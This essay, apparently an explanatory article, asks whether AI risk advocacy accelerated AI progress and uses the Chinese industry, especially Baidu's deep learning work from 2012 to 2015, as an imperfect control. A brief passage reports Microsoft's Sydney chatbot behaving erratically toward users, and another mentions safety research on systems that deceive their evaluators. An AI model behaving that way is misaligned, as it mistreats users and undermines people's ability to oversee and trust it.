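# Chinese AI as a test of whether AI risk advocacy sped up AI

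## The claim that AI risk advocates sped up AI, and why China is used to test it

AI risk advocacy is the writing, organising and funding done by people who warn that advanced AI could be catastrophic for humanity. Most of them belong to one or both of two overlapping groups, rationalists and effective altruists. The rationalists gathered around Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught researcher who has written about the danger of superhuman machines since the early 2000s and co-founded an institute to study it. Effective altruists try to do the most good with their money and working time, and many came to rank AI risk among their top priorities. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* brought the argument to more readers.

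Some critics, many of them close to the movement, argue that AI risk advocates sped up the technology they feared. They say advocates helped three leading Western laboratories (DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic) start and grow, and that researchers who shared the worry developed methods that turned language models into products. By the advocates' own reasoning, a speed-up would matter because it leaves less time to make the technology safe. Defenders answer that other people would soon have done the same things.

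China offers a way to check that answer. Chinese firms built a capable AI industry largely outside the movement, so China can serve as a control, a case without the suspected cause that helps to judge what would have happened anyway.

### Deep learning and language models

The systems in dispute all use deep learning, a method in which engineers train a program on examples instead of writing out its rules. The program is a neural network, made of many layers of simple arithmetic whose results depend on adjustable numbers called parameters. During training, a computer runs an example through the network, measures how far the output is from the right answer, and shifts each parameter slightly to reduce the error. After millions of these steps, the network can usually handle examples it was not trained on. The arithmetic runs well on graphics processors (GPUs), chips that Nvidia and others first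 designed for video games. In 2012, three researchers at the University of Toronto used two GPUs to train AlexNet, a network that won an image recognition contest by a wide margin, and large technology companies began to compete for people who could train such networks.

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. Most language models now use the transformer, a design that Google researchers published in 2017 and that runs efficiently across many GPUs. In 2020 OpenAI researchers published scaling laws, which describe how prediction error falls along a smooth curve as parameters, data and training compute (the total arithmetic used in training) increase. A laboratory that trusts the curve can estimate how much lower the error of a model a hundred times larger will be before paying to train it.

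A model with only this training continues whatever text it is given and doesn't follow instructions reliably. One way to improve this is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People pick the better of the model's answers, and engineers train a second network to predict those choices. The engineers then train the language model to give answers that the second network scores highly. OpenAI used RLHF on ChatGPT before releasing it in November 2022.

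### From DeepMind to Anthropic

The earliest part of the claim concerns funding for DeepMind, which Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded in London in 2010. Yudkowsky's institute ran a yearly conference on advanced AI, and by the usual account he introduced Hassabis and Legg to Peter Thiel, an investor who already supported the institute. Thiel invested in DeepMind, and Google bought the company in 2014.

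Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote on Twitter in February 2023 that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to accelerate artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people at most tasks). He credited Yudkowsky with helping DeepMind get funded when few investors took AGI seriously, and with a part in the decision to start OpenAI. Coming from a founder, this is good evidence that Yudkowsky had influence, but weaker evidence that he sped up AI. Yudkowsky thinks OpenAI endangers everyone, so the compliment was partly a jab, and Altman knows no better than anyone else whether a similar company would have appeared without Yudkowsky.

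OpenAI opened in December 2015 as a non-profit laboratory. Elon Musk, one of its first backers, had publicly recommended Bostrom's book the year before and did not want to leave AGI to Google. In 2017 Open Philanthropy, the largest funder associated with effective altruism, granted OpenAI $30 million. Ideas about AI risk probably mattered more than the grant, since Microsoft invested $1 billion only two years later.

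The charge is more specific about GPT-3, the 175-billion-parameter language model that OpenAI published in 2020. *Maybe it was worse to be right about AI*, an essay by the blogger and long-standing effective altruist henryaj, retells the story from the journalist Karen Hao's account. The essay is undated, but it mentions an attack on the model-hosting company Hugging Face in the week it was written, which points to July 2026. Microsoft was about to deliver a supercomputer with ten thousand Nvidia V100 GPUs, and Dario Amodei, then a research leader at OpenAI, wanted to use all of them for one model. Many colleagues doubted that it would work, and some preferred to grow the models in smaller steps. Amodei saw scaling as the fastest path to AGI, and other leaders backed him.

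According to henryaj, Amodei was an early effective altruist, and a small group of effective altruists worked out the scaling laws that made training runs costing hundreds of millions of dollars look like a safe bet. Hao's account supports the claim that one determined person overrode considerable doubt. It is harder to establish whether concern about risk drove him, and he needed managers who would approve the run and a partner who would build the computer. In the same essay, henryaj claims that nobody else was obviously spending millions on language models or wanted to. This can be checked against other firms' records, including those of Chinese firms. Still, henryaj concedes that all of this might have happened anyway.

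Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic, a company devoted to AI safety, in 2021. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and a long-time funder of work on AI risk, led its first investment round. Anthropic's link to AI risk advocacy is clear, but its effect on the pace of AI is less so. In a 2023 forum exchange, one commenter blamed Anthropic for shortening the time to transformative AI by three to five months, arguing that competition had pushed OpenAI to release ChatGPT and GPT-4 sooner. The other writer objected that releasing a product some months early does not bring transformative AI forward by as much, because research and scaling would have continued privately. The commenter thought that early releases also attract money and talent, so the number of months by which the products came early was, if anything, a minimum estimate of the effect.

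Other participants in these debates emphasize advocates' influence on the direction of AI research. In their view, advocates did a small share of all AI research but a much larger share of the research by people who took AGI seriously, and those people laid out the conceptual roadmap that the rest of the field later followed. Such an effect would barely show up in budgets or staff numbers.

### Christiano's defence of RLHF, and the price of ChatGPT

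The argument over RLHF has produced the most explicit numbers, partly because one of the method's inventors defended himself in public. *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (Christiano, 2023) explains why Paul Christiano worked on RLHF at OpenAI between 2017 and 2020. He wanted to study harder safety problems, such as systems that learn to deceive or overpower the people who evaluate them, and he thought nobody could do this productively until the basic method worked. On whether this work sped up AI, he argued that training a model to imitate good human answers works nearly as well as RLHF, and that commercial pressure would have led others to RLHF anyway. He also argued that safety researchers are few and do not aim to speed up AI, and that each additional researcher contributes less in a crowded field. Finally, he argued that holding back a useful method leads to a later and more abrupt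 jump in progress.

His "wild guess" was that he had sped up AI by a few tenths of a percent over the period and brought powerful AI forward by a few days. The two figures agree, since 0.3 percent of four years is a little over four days. But he also recalled that before 2017 most machine learning researchers he talked to thought it impractical to train on expensive human judgements. This supports his critics, because it suggests that the method was not about to appear elsewhere.

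A critic replied in the comments that ChatGPT alone had advanced AI capabilities as much as roughly $10 billion of additional investment would have, by setting off a race between Google and Microsoft and raising OpenAI's valuation. The critic gave RLHF most of the credit, arguing that in the year and a half since GPT-3, no other laboratory except Anthropic, which employed many of the same people, had built its own RLHF system. The gap between GPT-3 and ChatGPT was closer to two and a half years, which strengthens the point. Christiano thought ChatGPT had spread because it was easy to access and built for conversation, and because the public had not noticed how far language models had come since GPT-3. He thought people would have noticed by the release of GPT-4 at the latest.

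The two then estimated how much sooner the added investment would bring AGI. The critic guessed that total AI investment in 2023 would be $200 billion to $500 billion, counting what companies such as Google spend internally. Ten billion dollars is 2 to 5 percent of that. Christiano accepted the proportion and estimated that an increase of that size would bring AGI forward by one to two weeks, or by less than a week if it lasted a single year. He guessed that withholding ChatGPT altogether would have delayed AGI by one to four weeks. The critic believed that the money ChatGPT attracted went more directly towards AGI than most AI spending, with perhaps three to five times the effect per dollar, and estimated 8 to 16 weeks.

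Another participant thought $50 billion was a more likely figure for the major companies that year. $10 billion would be 20 percent of that, so the conversion into weeks depends on a total that nobody in the exchange had measured. Christiano had also complained that if every notable event gets credit for $10 billion, the credits soon exceed the total variation to be explained. He later corrected himself, because the variances add up rather than the effect sizes. If investment varies with a standard deviation of $100 billion, a hundred independent events worth $10 billion each would together account for exactly that variation, since 100 × 10² = 100².

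The critic saw Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which called itself Sydney and behaved erratically towards users in February 2023, as a natural experiment. An outside observer guessed that Microsoft had trained it for some months on example conversations without RLHF. The result seemed too unruly to sell. Others replied that Microsoft had probably trained it badly. Sydney repeated itself in ways that earlier models without RLHF did not. Since the account of Microsoft's training method is a guess, the case is weak evidence for either side.

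Conjecture, a London AI safety company, attacked the reasoning behind these small numbers in *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023). It argued that progress grows exponentially for long stretches, so a small early push has large effects later. It also argued that "others would have done it" assumes an efficient market, which a field with few researchers at the cutting edge does not have. Its example is chain-of-thought prompting, in which a user gets better answers by having the model write out intermediate steps. A small circle around the game AI Dungeon knew the technique for a few years before laboratories adopted it.

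The example is a good one, but the exponential argument is less favourable to Conjecture than it looks. If capability doubles every year and someone raises it by 2 percent today, the absolute gap keeps widening. Yet capability reaches any fixed threshold only log₂(1.02) years earlier, about ten days, however distant the threshold is. For a larger shift, the push must raise the growth rate itself, for example by drawing in investors who then stay. The disagreement is therefore about whether ChatGPT and GPT-3 lastingly changed the rate of investment.

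Christiano made a broader concession in the same discussion. He thought the big argument for a harmful effect was that safety-minded people had helped train language models in the first place, and that RLHF mattered less. But he denied that the GPT line began as a safety project. Mainstream language researchers at Google designed the transformer, and Alec Radford introduced GPT pre-training at OpenAI with no connection to alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend.

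### A world without Yudkowsky and Bostrom

One writer has imagined removing the whole AI risk movement, rather than one method or product, in a short fictional history where Yudkowsky never spoke to Bostrom, Hassabis or Altman and nobody founded DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic. AlexNet and the transformer still appear. In 2021, cloud services quietly add language models with abilities somewhere between those of GPT-2 and GPT-3, and companies use them for procurement and customer support. Nobody talks about making the models much larger, so training runs reach the scale of GPT-3.5 only around 2025 and that of GPT-4 in 2026. Profits then pay for rapid scaling on better and cheaper chips, and by 2028 most of the delay has gone. The writer concludes that discovering scaling later would have led to faster progress afterwards, with less attention to safety, but says the story is not evidence.

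One commenter disagreed, expecting that a world without Yudkowsky, Bostrom or any direct replacement would look much like the real one, perhaps six months to a year behind by 2025. The commenter argued that the idea of thinking machines was already familiar from philosophy classes, science fiction, the Turing test and the chess computer Deep Blue, and that writers such as Ray Kurzweil were already projecting when computers would overtake people. In this view, Yudkowsky's introductions of founders to funders seemed to have sped up something that many others were pursuing. The story's author replied that people too easily treat technology as predetermined, arguing that interest in solar power lapsed for a couple of decades and that the firms that would have led AI without OpenAI, such as Microsoft and Facebook, had other goals.

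### Why the estimates are hard to check, and what China adds

Estimates of the speedup range from a few days to a year, partly because people imagine removing different things from history: one researcher's work, one product, one company, or a whole movement. The rest of the spread comes from different guesses about how quickly someone else would have stepped in. Nobody can rerun history to check, and comparing Western laboratories cannot settle the question because they shared staff, investors and ideas. For example, Anthropic's early use of RLHF doesn't show whether outsiders would have found the method, because Anthropic's people brought it from OpenAI.

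Chinese companies come closer to being outsiders. They had large revenues, a huge home market and strong researchers, and in the early years few of their leaders seem to have had much contact with Yudkowsky's or Bostrom's circles. Four firms matter most for the comparison:

- Baidu, which runs China's leading search engine, was among the first companies in the country to invest heavily in deep learning.
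- SenseTime, founded in Hong Kong in 2014, sells face recognition and other image analysis software.
- Alibaba, an e-commerce and cloud computing group, develops the Qwen family of language models.
- DeepSeek, which grew out of a hedge fund, alarmed American investors in January 2025 when, as Fortune (2025) reported, it had potentially matched leading American models at a fraction of the cost.

If the AI risk movement sped up AI only slightly, Chinese firms with ample money and talent should have moved towards larger models for their own commercial reasons. If scaling instead depended on a few people who believed in AGI early, those firms should not have pursued it until OpenAI showed that it worked.

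The essay and the forum debates described above mention China only in passing, and none of the writers uses its record to test the claim. Their remarks about China support opposite conclusions. In the fictional history, a handful of Chinese laboratories continue the research alongside Google and Microsoft with no movement to prompt them. henryaj assumes that American efforts spurred on the Chinese laboratory whose open model, Kimi, came close to Anthropic's Opus 4.8, and suspects that scaling to stay ahead of China may simply have started the race. The essay responds to *The AI people have been right a lot*, in which the journalist Dylan Matthews regretted having dismissed the warnings, and it is mainly about what effective altruists did in America.

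China is also an imperfect control, because any effect of advocacy on DeepMind or OpenAI could reach it through those laboratories' results, even if no Chinese engineer had read Yudkowsky. Researchers in Beijing could download the GPT-3 paper the day it appeared, and for most of the period their employers could buy the same Nvidia chips.

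## What a later Chinese date can and cannot prove

A Chinese model that followed a similar American one may be a copy, or it may be something its makers would have built anyway. Comparing dates can sometimes separate the two. Take a single result, such as the first language model above a certain size, and define four quantities:

- A is the date when a Western laboratory published the result.
- C is the date when a Chinese laboratory reached it.
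- I is the independent date, when the Chinese laboratory would have reached it without first seeing it achieved in the West.
- d is the copying time, which a capable laboratory needs to reproduce a result once it knows that the result is possible.

The Chinese laboratory can arrive by its own route at I or by copying at A + d, and it arrives by whichever route is quicker:

C ≈ min(I, A + d)

Historians know A and C and can estimate d from similar projects. They can't observe I unless it comes first.

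If C comes so soon after A that nobody could have finished a copy, the Chinese laboratory must have taken its own route, so C equals I. Without the Western laboratory, the Chinese one would still have reached the result at C, so the world would have waited at most C − A longer. The wait might have been shorter, because another Western firm could have reached it first.

If C falls at about A + d, the lag is just the copying time, and we can conclude only that I is no earlier than C. It could be a week later or thirty years later, so the comparison puts no upper limit on how much advocacy sped up AI. It doesn't prove the critics right either, since an American rival may have been a month behind.

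Suppose copying a result takes 9 to 15 months and a Western laboratory publishes one in month 0. A Chinese laboratory that reaches the same result in month 3 is too early to have copied it, so the Western laboratory brought the result forward by at most three months. If the Chinese laboratory finishes in month 12, it may have copied, and without the Western publication it might have finished in month 12, month 30 or month 120. Actual Chinese models of GPT-3's size came roughly a year after it, which is close to the second example.

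### Evidence from before the finish

The dates when a project began and ordered its hardware are also evidence. Suppose the laboratory that finished in month 12 had begun work in month −5 and ordered its GPUs in month −3. It can't have taken the idea from a paper published in month 0, though it may still have found a shortcut there. If it had been on schedule to finish in month 16 and the paper saved it four months, then I is month 16, and the Western laboratory brought the result forward by at most 16 months. This limit is loose, but the finish date alone gives no limit.

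Start dates can also support the critics' case. If several rich firms had no such project in month 0 and all began one in month 1, they probably weren't about to begin without outside prompting.

However, a project's size can change after it starts. A team might plan a model with one billion parameters, read about a Western model with a hundred billion, and then build one that large. The project's start date is good evidence that the team was interested in language models before the Western result, but that result prompted the decision to scale. A chip order is better evidence of that decision because it has a date and a quantity and costs money. But cloud companies buy GPUs for many purposes, so an order placed before month 0 may have had nothing to do with language models.

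Citations are weaker evidence than purchases. If Chinese researchers write that a Western result prompted their work, its influence is hard to dispute. If they mention it only in passing, they may have added the reference shortly before publication, and if they don't mention it, they may have known of it and left it out. Their later recollections also call for some caution. The sociologist Robert K. Merton, in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963), remarked that few scientists stay calm on learning that their best work is "only" a rediscovery. Scientists in that position have a reason to stress their independence.

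Some fields keep better records of independent discovery than AI does. *How common is independent discovery?*, Clancy's review of the research, describes how structural biologists deposit their protein models in a shared data bank, which usually keeps them confidential until publication. Two researchers, Hill and Stein, used the deposits to find cases where two teams were working on the same protein before either had published. Until 2013, American law gave a patent to the first inventor instead of the first applicant, so the patent office had to investigate who had invented what and when. AI laboratories have no such register, so historians have to work from papers, purchases and interviews.

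### Galton's problem

Anthropologists ran into the same difficulty in the nineteenth century. In *On a Method of Investigating the Development of Institutions* (1889), Edward Tylor tabulated the marriage customs of about 350 peoples and counted how often one custom accompanied another. More than thirty of these peoples named a father after his child, calling him, for example, "father of Mary". In 22 of them, husbands also lived with their wives' families, compared with about 11 expected by chance. Tylor took such patterns as evidence of causes that act on all of humanity.

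Francis Galton, a pioneer of statistics, heard Tylor present the work and objected that the peoples might not be separate cases. One people may have borrowed a custom from another, or both may have inherited it from common ancestors. The journal printed the exchange as Galton's *Discussion on 'On a method of investigating the development of institutions'* (1889). *Parasites and politics*, a later article on cross-cultural statistics, summarises his point by describing customs with a common source as duplicate copies of one original. Anthropologists call this Galton's problem.

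Researchers who compare countries still make the mistake of treating them as independent cases. Claessens, Kyritsis and Atkinson (2023), in *Cross-national analyses require additional controls to account for the non-independence of nations*, simulated data for 236 nations in which nearby nations resembled each other and the two variables under study had no causal connection. When the resemblance was strong, an ordinary regression that treated every nation as a separate case found a false connection in up to 77 percent of the datasets, instead of the expected 5 percent. They also reanalysed twelve published findings with controls for geographic and linguistic closeness, and half of the estimates were compatible with no association.

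Likewise, if ten Chinese firms each release a chatbot in the year after ChatGPT, those releases aren't ten independent signs that China would have built chatbots anyway. Tylor could hardly rule out borrowing, because his tables recorded which peoples had a custom but not when they acquired it. But AI results usually have dates, and a short enough gap between two results rules out copying.

### Interference between units

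Statisticians call a closely related problem interference between units, where a unit is anything that can receive a treatment, such as a patient, a field or a country. *Interference and Sensitivity Analysis* (VanderWeele, Tchetgen Tchetgen and Halloran, 2014) uses the statistician David Cox's definition, under which there is no interference if the observation on one unit does not depend on which treatments the others get. In farm trials, a treatment on one plot can affect the next, so researchers sometimes leave fallow rows between plots.

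Vaccines also protect unvaccinated children, because vaccinated children are less likely to infect others. Britain began routine vaccination against meningococcal C disease in November 1999, and about 75 percent of children and adolescents had the vaccine. Among the unvaccinated, the yearly rate fell from 4.08 cases per 100,000 in 1998–99 to 1.36 in 2001–02, a drop of 67 percent. Using unvaccinated children in 2002 as a control would therefore have underestimated the programme's effect.

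VanderWeele and colleagues also work through an illustrative cholera trial in which the two parts of the vaccine's effect can be added. In groups where half the people were vaccinated, vaccinated people had 1.30 fewer cases per 1,000 a year than their unvaccinated neighbours. Those neighbours had 2.81 fewer cases than unvaccinated people in groups with 30 percent coverage. The total difference is 4.11, more than three times the difference within the half-vaccinated groups.

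The dates of AI results divide in the same way:

I − A = (C − A) + (I − C)

C − A is the visible lag. I − C is how much earlier the Chinese result came because of the Western one, which is zero when the Chinese laboratory worked independently and may be very large when it copied. The cholera researchers could estimate the second part because they had groups with lower coverage, but there is no comparable group of Chinese engineers who never saw a Western paper.

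Economists have tried several ways to correct contaminated comparisons. A synthetic control study estimates what would have happened without a policy by combining untreated places, weighted so that the mixture resembles the treated place before the policy began. If the policy also affected those places, they "no longer represent valid counterfactuals", in the words of *Bayesian shrinkage priors for penalized synthetic control estimators* (2025). The simplest correction is to drop the affected places, but *Estimation and Inference for Synthetic Control Methods with Spillover Effects* (2019) points out that sometimes most or all of the places are affected, and that the affected ones are often crucial to a good match.

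*The inclusive synthetic control method* (Di Stefano and Mellace, 2024) keeps the affected places in the comparison and solves a system of equations for the effect on each. It re-estimates the effect of reunification on West German incomes while allowing for its effects on Austria. This kind of correction needs data from before the treatment on several comparable places. With AI, China is the only country of comparable weight, and its deep learning researchers have read Western papers from the start.

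A more modest approach suits the Chinese case better. In *Reasoning about Interference Between Units*, Bowers, Fredrickson and Panagopoulos (2012) recommend modelling how treating some units may affect the others, then testing that model. The formula for C is a small model of this kind. It assumes that a Western result speeds up a Chinese one only after a delay of d, which is false if, for example, engineers hear of the result before publication.

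### How often people invent the same thing separately

When a Chinese date fits copying, the size of the gap between C and I depends on how readily people reinvent things. In 1922, "Are inventions inevitable?" by the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed some 150 discoveries and inventions that different people had made independently. Forty years later, Merton argued that discoveries become "virtually inevitable" once the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough investigators turn to the problem. He went further in an earlier paper, quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*, arguing that all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples, his word for independent repeats, and that discoveries made only once are the ones that need a special explanation. When the chemist Henry Cavendish died, he left many findings that nobody knew of, and other scientists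 made them again.

This is the general form of the defenders' answer. But critics of AI risk advocacy can accept Merton's condition, which requires both the knowledge and tools for a discovery and attention to the problem. The knowledge and tools were available by 2018, when any large firm could buy GPUs and read about the transformer. The critics claim that advocates supplied the attention by persuading founders and funders that AGI was worth pursuing. If so, Merton's theory would explain why the result came when it did without showing that it had to come then.

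Lists like Ogburn and Thomas's also leave out discoveries that nobody repeated, so they can't be used to estimate how common repeats are. Clancy collects attempts to measure this, including a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics in which 1.2 percent said someone had already beaten them to their current project. If people are on average halfway through a project, the risk over a whole project is about 2.5 percent. Hill and Stein found independent work on 2.9 percent of proteins. Clancy then supposes that someone drops an idea and that each year there is a 2 to 3 percent chance of another person publishing it. The chance that nobody has published it after twenty years is then 54 to 67 percent (0.97²⁰ to 0.98²⁰).

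These rates probably don't hold for large language models. If they did, the independent date could easily be decades after the Western one. Clancy concludes that independent discovery is relatively common for ideas that people know will be big, and language models drew far more interest than the average protein. But the two sides disagree about whether people outside OpenAI could tell in 2019 that scaling would be big.

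Direct evidence on independent discovery dates is scarce because, as Clancy notes, the people able to rediscover something usually hear of the discovery and stop trying. Wars have provided some exceptions. After 1914, the share of scientists' citations that went to work from the enemy side fell by 85 percent, and the two sides' papers grew less similar in topic each year until the war ended. During the Cold War, Soviet mathematicians developed whole subfields that Americans had barely touched. The Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis said in 1990 that Soviet scientists had done a lot of work on a kind of problem that had stumped him for twenty years.

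These episodes suggest that a China cut off from Western papers might have worked on other things instead of reaching GPT-3 a little later. That would make it hard to find a definite date at which China would have got there independently, but Chinese AI would not necessarily have been worse. Clancy doubts that the end of mathematicians' isolation had any dramatic effect on the quality of their work.

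### Earlier results, other Western firms, and money

Even a clean early date covers only one result. Suppose a Western laboratory publishes a first model in month 0 and a Chinese team copies it by month 12. The Western laboratory publishes a much better model in month 18, and the Chinese team matches it in month 21. Three months is too short for copying, so the team reached the second result independently, and the Western laboratory sped up that result by at most three months. But this limit assumes that the first model was still published, and the team learned to build such models by copying it. Without the Western laboratory, neither of its models would exist, and these dates put no limit on how late the Chinese team would have been.

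Galton's worry about common ancestors undermines a comparison with Chinese AI only if advocacy contributed to the shared ancestor. If the transformer came from mainstream language researchers at Google, as Christiano argued, a Chinese team can build on it and still be a fair control.

Western firms outside the movement, such as Google and Microsoft, can serve as a second control. Let W be the date when the quickest of them would have reached the result without seeing it done. The delay from removing an advocate-backed laboratory is then the earlier of I and W, minus A. Suppose the Chinese laboratory finishes in month 12 and appears to have copied the result, while Google began a similar project in month −6 and finishes in month 5 without help from the published result. The delay is then at most five months, whatever the Chinese laboratory would have done.

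Google and Microsoft had the same access to chips as OpenAI and hired from the same labour market, so a lag behind OpenAI would have fewer other explanations. But they have closer ties to the movement, since Google owns DeepMind and Microsoft has funded OpenAI. Chinese firms are further from the advocates but differ more from OpenAI in money, language and customers. Independent starts in both groups would be stronger evidence than a start in either alone. If both began after reading the same paper, their efforts are two copies of one original, as with Tylor's customs.

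A lag can also reflect a shortage of money or chips. In the example, a capable laboratory that starts copying at once should finish by month 15. A Chinese firm that finishes in month 24 may have lacked funds or chips, or it may not have been interested until customers asked. Shortages also distort the dates of independent results. If a Chinese laboratory has the idea early but waits a year for chips, the limit C − A will overstate how long the world would have waited, because a richer American firm with the same idea would have finished sooner.

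Finally, the copying time changes. It shrinks when a Western firm publishes open weights (a model's learned parameters, free to download and adapt) or when a rival can train its own model on the outputs of a stronger one (distillation). It grows when a laboratory demonstrates a product but keeps the method secret. A Chinese result in month 3 would no longer be a sign of independence if the team could have adapted downloaded weights in two months, or if it had hired an engineer from the Western laboratory six months before the paper came out.

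## 2012 to 2015: Baidu takes up deep learning

Baidu had a deep learning team before AlexNet made the method famous. Kai Yu, a machine learning researcher who had worked in California for the Japanese company NEC for six years, joined Baidu in April 2012 to run its work on speech and images. He opened a laboratory in Beijing in July, and Baidu's voice search began using deep learning in November. Speech recognition errors fell by a quarter, according to MIT Technology Review's *A Chinese Internet Giant Starts to Dream* (2014).

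AlexNet won its image recognition contest that autumn, only weeks before the new voice search went live, so it can't have prompted the project. But Baidu was building on earlier Western work. Researchers in Toronto and at Microsoft had published papers in 2011 showing that neural networks could improve speech recognition, and Yu had organised a workshop with several leading deep learning researchers in 2009.

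### The auction for Hinton's group

One of those researchers was Geoffrey Hinton, the Toronto professor who built AlexNet with his students Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever. When Yu saw how accurate AlexNet was, Baidu offered the three of them $12 million to join the company in Beijing. *Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023), a New York Times report, attributes the figure to three people who knew of the offer. Hinton turned it down, but the offer made him realise he had no idea what his group was worth. He consulted lawyers and decided to hold an auction.

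The bidders were Baidu, Google, Microsoft and DeepMind. The auction was at that December's NIPS machine learning conference, according to BestHub's *How Baidu Almost Snagged Hinton*, which retells a book by Metz. DeepMind soon dropped out. Microsoft left when the price passed $30 million, came back at $37 million and left again. Baidu and Google kept bidding until the price reached $44 million. The bids were still rising, but Hinton stopped the auction because he and his students wanted to work for Google. Google completed the purchase in March 2013.

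Three of the four bidders had no known tie to AI risk advocacy at the time. DeepMind, which had met its first major investor through Yudkowsky, was a small start-up and dropped out early, so the price would probably have been much the same without DeepMind. The auction also affected DeepMind. Metz and his co-authors write that Demis Hassabis had always promised his staff independence, but decided he had to sell once large companies were paying such sums for researchers. Google bought DeepMind for $650 million.

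Baidu's offer had prompted the auction, so in this case Chinese AI, the supposed control, influenced a laboratory it was being compared with. Baidu also came close to hiring Sutskever, who helped found OpenAI three years later.

### What Baidu wanted from it

In January 2013 Robin Li, Baidu's chief executive, announced an Institute of Deep Learning, which he hoped would one day rank with Bell Labs and Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto. By April it had an office in Cupertino, California, where Yu was hiring. According to The Register's *Baidu muscles in on Google’s turf with Silicon Valley deep learning lab*, Yu's dream was to build software that could do what a human brain does. That sounds like the ambition of DeepMind's founders, but Baidu's projects were closer to its existing business.

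Errors in reading printed text fell by almost a third, which made Baidu's translation app better at translating restaurant menus. Users of its mobile search could photograph an object and find similar pictures. A neural network learned which features of an ad made people click and chose ads accordingly, so Baidu could charge more. Li told investors in April 2014 that the technology had helped raise first-quarter revenue and profit. These are the company's own claims, and nobody outside seems to have checked them. They are still good evidence of motive, because Li was telling shareholders why the spending made sense.

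Andrew Ng, who became Baidu's chief scientist in May 2014, described a similar range of uses in an interview with Harris (2015), *Baidu's chief scientist explains why computers won't take over the world*. Baidu used deep learning for web search, image search and advertising, and also to detect computer security threats and predict a day ahead which hard disks would fail. Early on, it had built an internal platform that let engineers who weren't AI researchers try the method on their own problems.

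Ng was already well known. He had taught at Stanford and helped to set up Google Brain, the project whose network learned to recognise cats from YouTube videos. Baidu announced his appointment on 16 May, along with a plan to invest $300 million in a larger laboratory in Sunnyvale, near Google's headquarters. MIT Technology Review reported that the money would be spent over five years and would also pay for a development office on the same floor.

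Accounts of the planned staff size differ. *China's Baidu scores artificial-intelligence coup* (2014), a San Jose Mercury News report, puts it at up to 200 employees, and Dataconomy (2014) at 150 to 200 by the end of 2015. Ng was aiming for 70 researchers and engineers in the laboratory by then, so the larger numbers probably include the development office. An IEEE Spectrum reporter later found about 60 researchers in the laboratory.

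Baidu planned to spend $300 million over five years, though it may have spent more or less. Spread evenly, that is $60 million a year, twice the whole grant that Open Philanthropy made to OpenAI three years later. It was still a modest sum for Baidu, which had recently paid $1.9 billion for a company that distributed mobile apps.

Government policy can't explain the decision, since China's national AI plan dates from 2017. In the World Economic Forum's *Why China’s AI breakthroughs should come as no surprise*, a writer who worked at Baidu from about 2013 to 2016 recalls Li's personal commitment to making AI central to the company. The writer's broader claim that China's rise in AI was inevitable calls for caution, but the recollection fits what Li was telling investors at the time.

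### Deep Speech

The Sunnyvale laboratory's first big result was a speech recogniser, which *Deep Speech* (Hannun, Case and colleagues, 2014) presented that December. Speech systems at the time were chains of separate parts. Engineers designed the measurements that represented the sound, statistical models matched these to phonemes (the distinct sounds of a language), and a dictionary turned phonemes into words.

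Deep Speech replaced most of the chain with a single five-layer neural network. The network took in a spectrogram, a record of how much energy a sound has at each pitch over time. For each moment, it output a probability for each letter of the alphabet, a space, an apostrophe and a blank.

The team trained the network without having to mark which instant of a recording went with which letter, using a method that Alex Graves and three colleagues had published in 2006. The method adds up the probabilities of all the ways to line up the correct transcript with the recording, and training raises that total. A separate model of common word sequences corrected the network's spelling, for example changing "arther n tickets for the game" to "are there any tickets for the game".

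The team chose a simple network because it ran fast on several GPUs at once, which let them train on far more speech. They recorded 5,000 hours of people reading aloud and added background noise from thousands of video clips. Some readers wore headphones playing loud noise, because people change how they speak when they can't hear themselves well.

On a standard test of telephone conversations, Deep Speech got 16.0 percent of the words wrong, compared with 18.4 percent for the best system published before it. But Deep Speech had learned from 2,300 hours of conversations and the older system from only 300. When Deep Speech was trained on the same 300 hours, its error rate was 25.9 percent, so its simpler design did better because it could use more data.

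Baidu's researchers also compared Deep Speech with commercial services on noisy recordings. Deep Speech got 19.1 percent of words wrong, Google's service 30.5 percent, Microsoft's Bing 36.1 percent and Apple's service 43.8 percent. The researchers had made the test themselves with ten speakers, and they counted only the 82 noisy clips for which every system returned an answer. On clean recordings, Deep Speech and Google's service both got about 6.6 percent of words wrong.

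A year later, *Deep Speech 2* (Amodei, Anubhai and colleagues, 2015) extended the approach to Mandarin. On 100 short voice queries, a small sample of the kind of speech Baidu cared about most, the Mandarin system had a character error rate of 3.7 percent, compared with 4.0 percent for five people working together. In English, on recordings made in places such as buses and cafés, the system still made nearly twice as many errors as people did (21.8 against 11.8 percent).

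The team also measured how its English error rate depended on the amount of training speech:

| Hours of training speech | Word error rate | Fall from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 120 | 29.2% | |
| 1,200 | 13.8% | 53% |
| 12,000 | 8.5% | 39% |

Amodei and his co-authors described this as a power law in which ten times as much data cuts errors by about 40 percent, so the error is roughly proportional to N^(−0.22), where N is the number of hours of data. The rule fits the second step better than the first. Enlarging the network from 18 million to 100 million parameters also reduced the error rate from 10.6 to 7.8 percent. OpenAI's scaling laws have the same general form, and Baidu researchers measured such curves more widely in 2017.

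### How far behind Google was Baidu?

Google Brain started in 2011, about a year before Yu's laboratory. Baidu approached Hinton before Google did, but it lost the auction and did not hire a scientist of comparable fame until May 2014. By then Facebook had hired Yann LeCun, another pioneer of deep learning.

A lag of about a year doesn't prove that Baidu decided independently, because a rich company can copy the decision to open a laboratory within months. Baidu had a reputation for copying. MIT Technology Review mentions the joke that "C2C" stood for "copy to China", and lists a sparse search page, a head-mounted computer and a self-driving car project that resembled Google's. The reputation wasn't wholly deserved, since Li filed a patent in 1997 on ranking web pages by their incoming links, a year before Google's founders patented their similar method.

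Here, though, even if Baidu copied Google, that weakens the comparison only slightly. Google had taken up deep learning by 2011, three years before it bought DeepMind, and nobody in the dispute credits advocates with Google Brain. So without the advocates, large internet companies would have adopted deep learning at about the same time, even if Baidu would have done so much later on its own.

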